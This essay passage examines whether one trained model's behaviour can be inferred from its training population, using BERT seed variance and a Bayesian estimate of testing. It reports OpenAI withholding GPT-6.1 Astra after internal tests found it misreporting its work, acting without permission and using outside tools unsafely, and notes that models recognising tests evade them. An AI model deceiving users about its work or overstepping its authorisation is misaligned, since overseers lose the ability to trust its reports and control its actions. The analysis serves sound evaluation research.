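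Defenders of typicality can answer that a language model should be compared with networks that have the same architecture, data and loss, not with networks whose weights are random. Training may well produce an ordinary member of that group. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give one reason to expect some agreement within it. If networks compress their data by representing the process that generated the data, those that fit the data well should share some of that process's structure. If gradient descent behaves enough like a Bayesian learner, the theory of free energy would also imply that most of the probability lies with particular solutions.

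Yet the same researchers base their argument about alignment on the differences that remain. They quote Watanabe, who warns that inspecting the parameters of a singular model can't establish whether the model has learned what its designer intended, because those parameters have no unique role.

I think the defenders are right about the comparison, but being an ordinary member of a group is informative only if the members are alike. Pressure meets this condition because it is the sum of many nearly independent contributions, so the square-root rule applies. Copies of BERT, however, ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent in their accuracy on swapped sentences. BERT has about 110 million weights, and if its accuracy were a sum of that many small, independent contributions, the copies would have differed by about one part in 10,000. Neither the lowest-scoring nor the highest-scoring copy was unusual,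 because both came from the same procedure with different random numbers.

Physicists call a quantity self-averaging if it comes out nearly the same in every large sample. Loss on ordinary text and accuracy on BERT's standard test seem to be self-averaging across training runs. Accuracy on swapped sentences was not, and neither was the ability to add longer numbers in experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Nobody knows whether honesty or a tendency to exceed instructions is self-averaging. Researchers could find out for small models by training many copies and measuring how much these tendencies vary. If the variation shrank steadily as the models grew, it would become reasonable to assume that any one model's tendencies are typical.

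Until then, the most that a law about a population of models can supply is a starting estimate. Suppose that 10 per cent of models trained in a certain way exceed their instructions, and that a test catches 80 per cent of those and never flags a good model. For a model that passes, the chance that it is one of the bad ones falls to

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.2}{0.1\times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2 \text{ per cent}.$$

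The 10 per cent figure comes from the population, and testing the individual model improves on it. In practice, both the figure and the size of the improvement are hard to establish. A developer trains a frontier model too few times to estimate the share of bad runs, and the test catches fewer bad models if they can recognise it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced a decision of this kind on 28 September 2026, when it said it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model's predecessor, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the public version, exceeded the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 per cent. If the test had 100 cases, for example, a score of zero would still be compatible with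 a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

GPT-6.1 Astra did not continue the improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas, according to the Wall Street Journal's report, which Mint published as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. It was more deceptive, not always telling users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

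The model was better in other respects. It could complete harder tasks without help, and it wrote better. Jain also said that it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, or on how it reports its work to users.

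The Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called the decision a delay. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra under that name. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

In these accounts, the evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra came from internal tests of that model. None of them describes a forecast based on earlier models or a scaling law as part of the decision.
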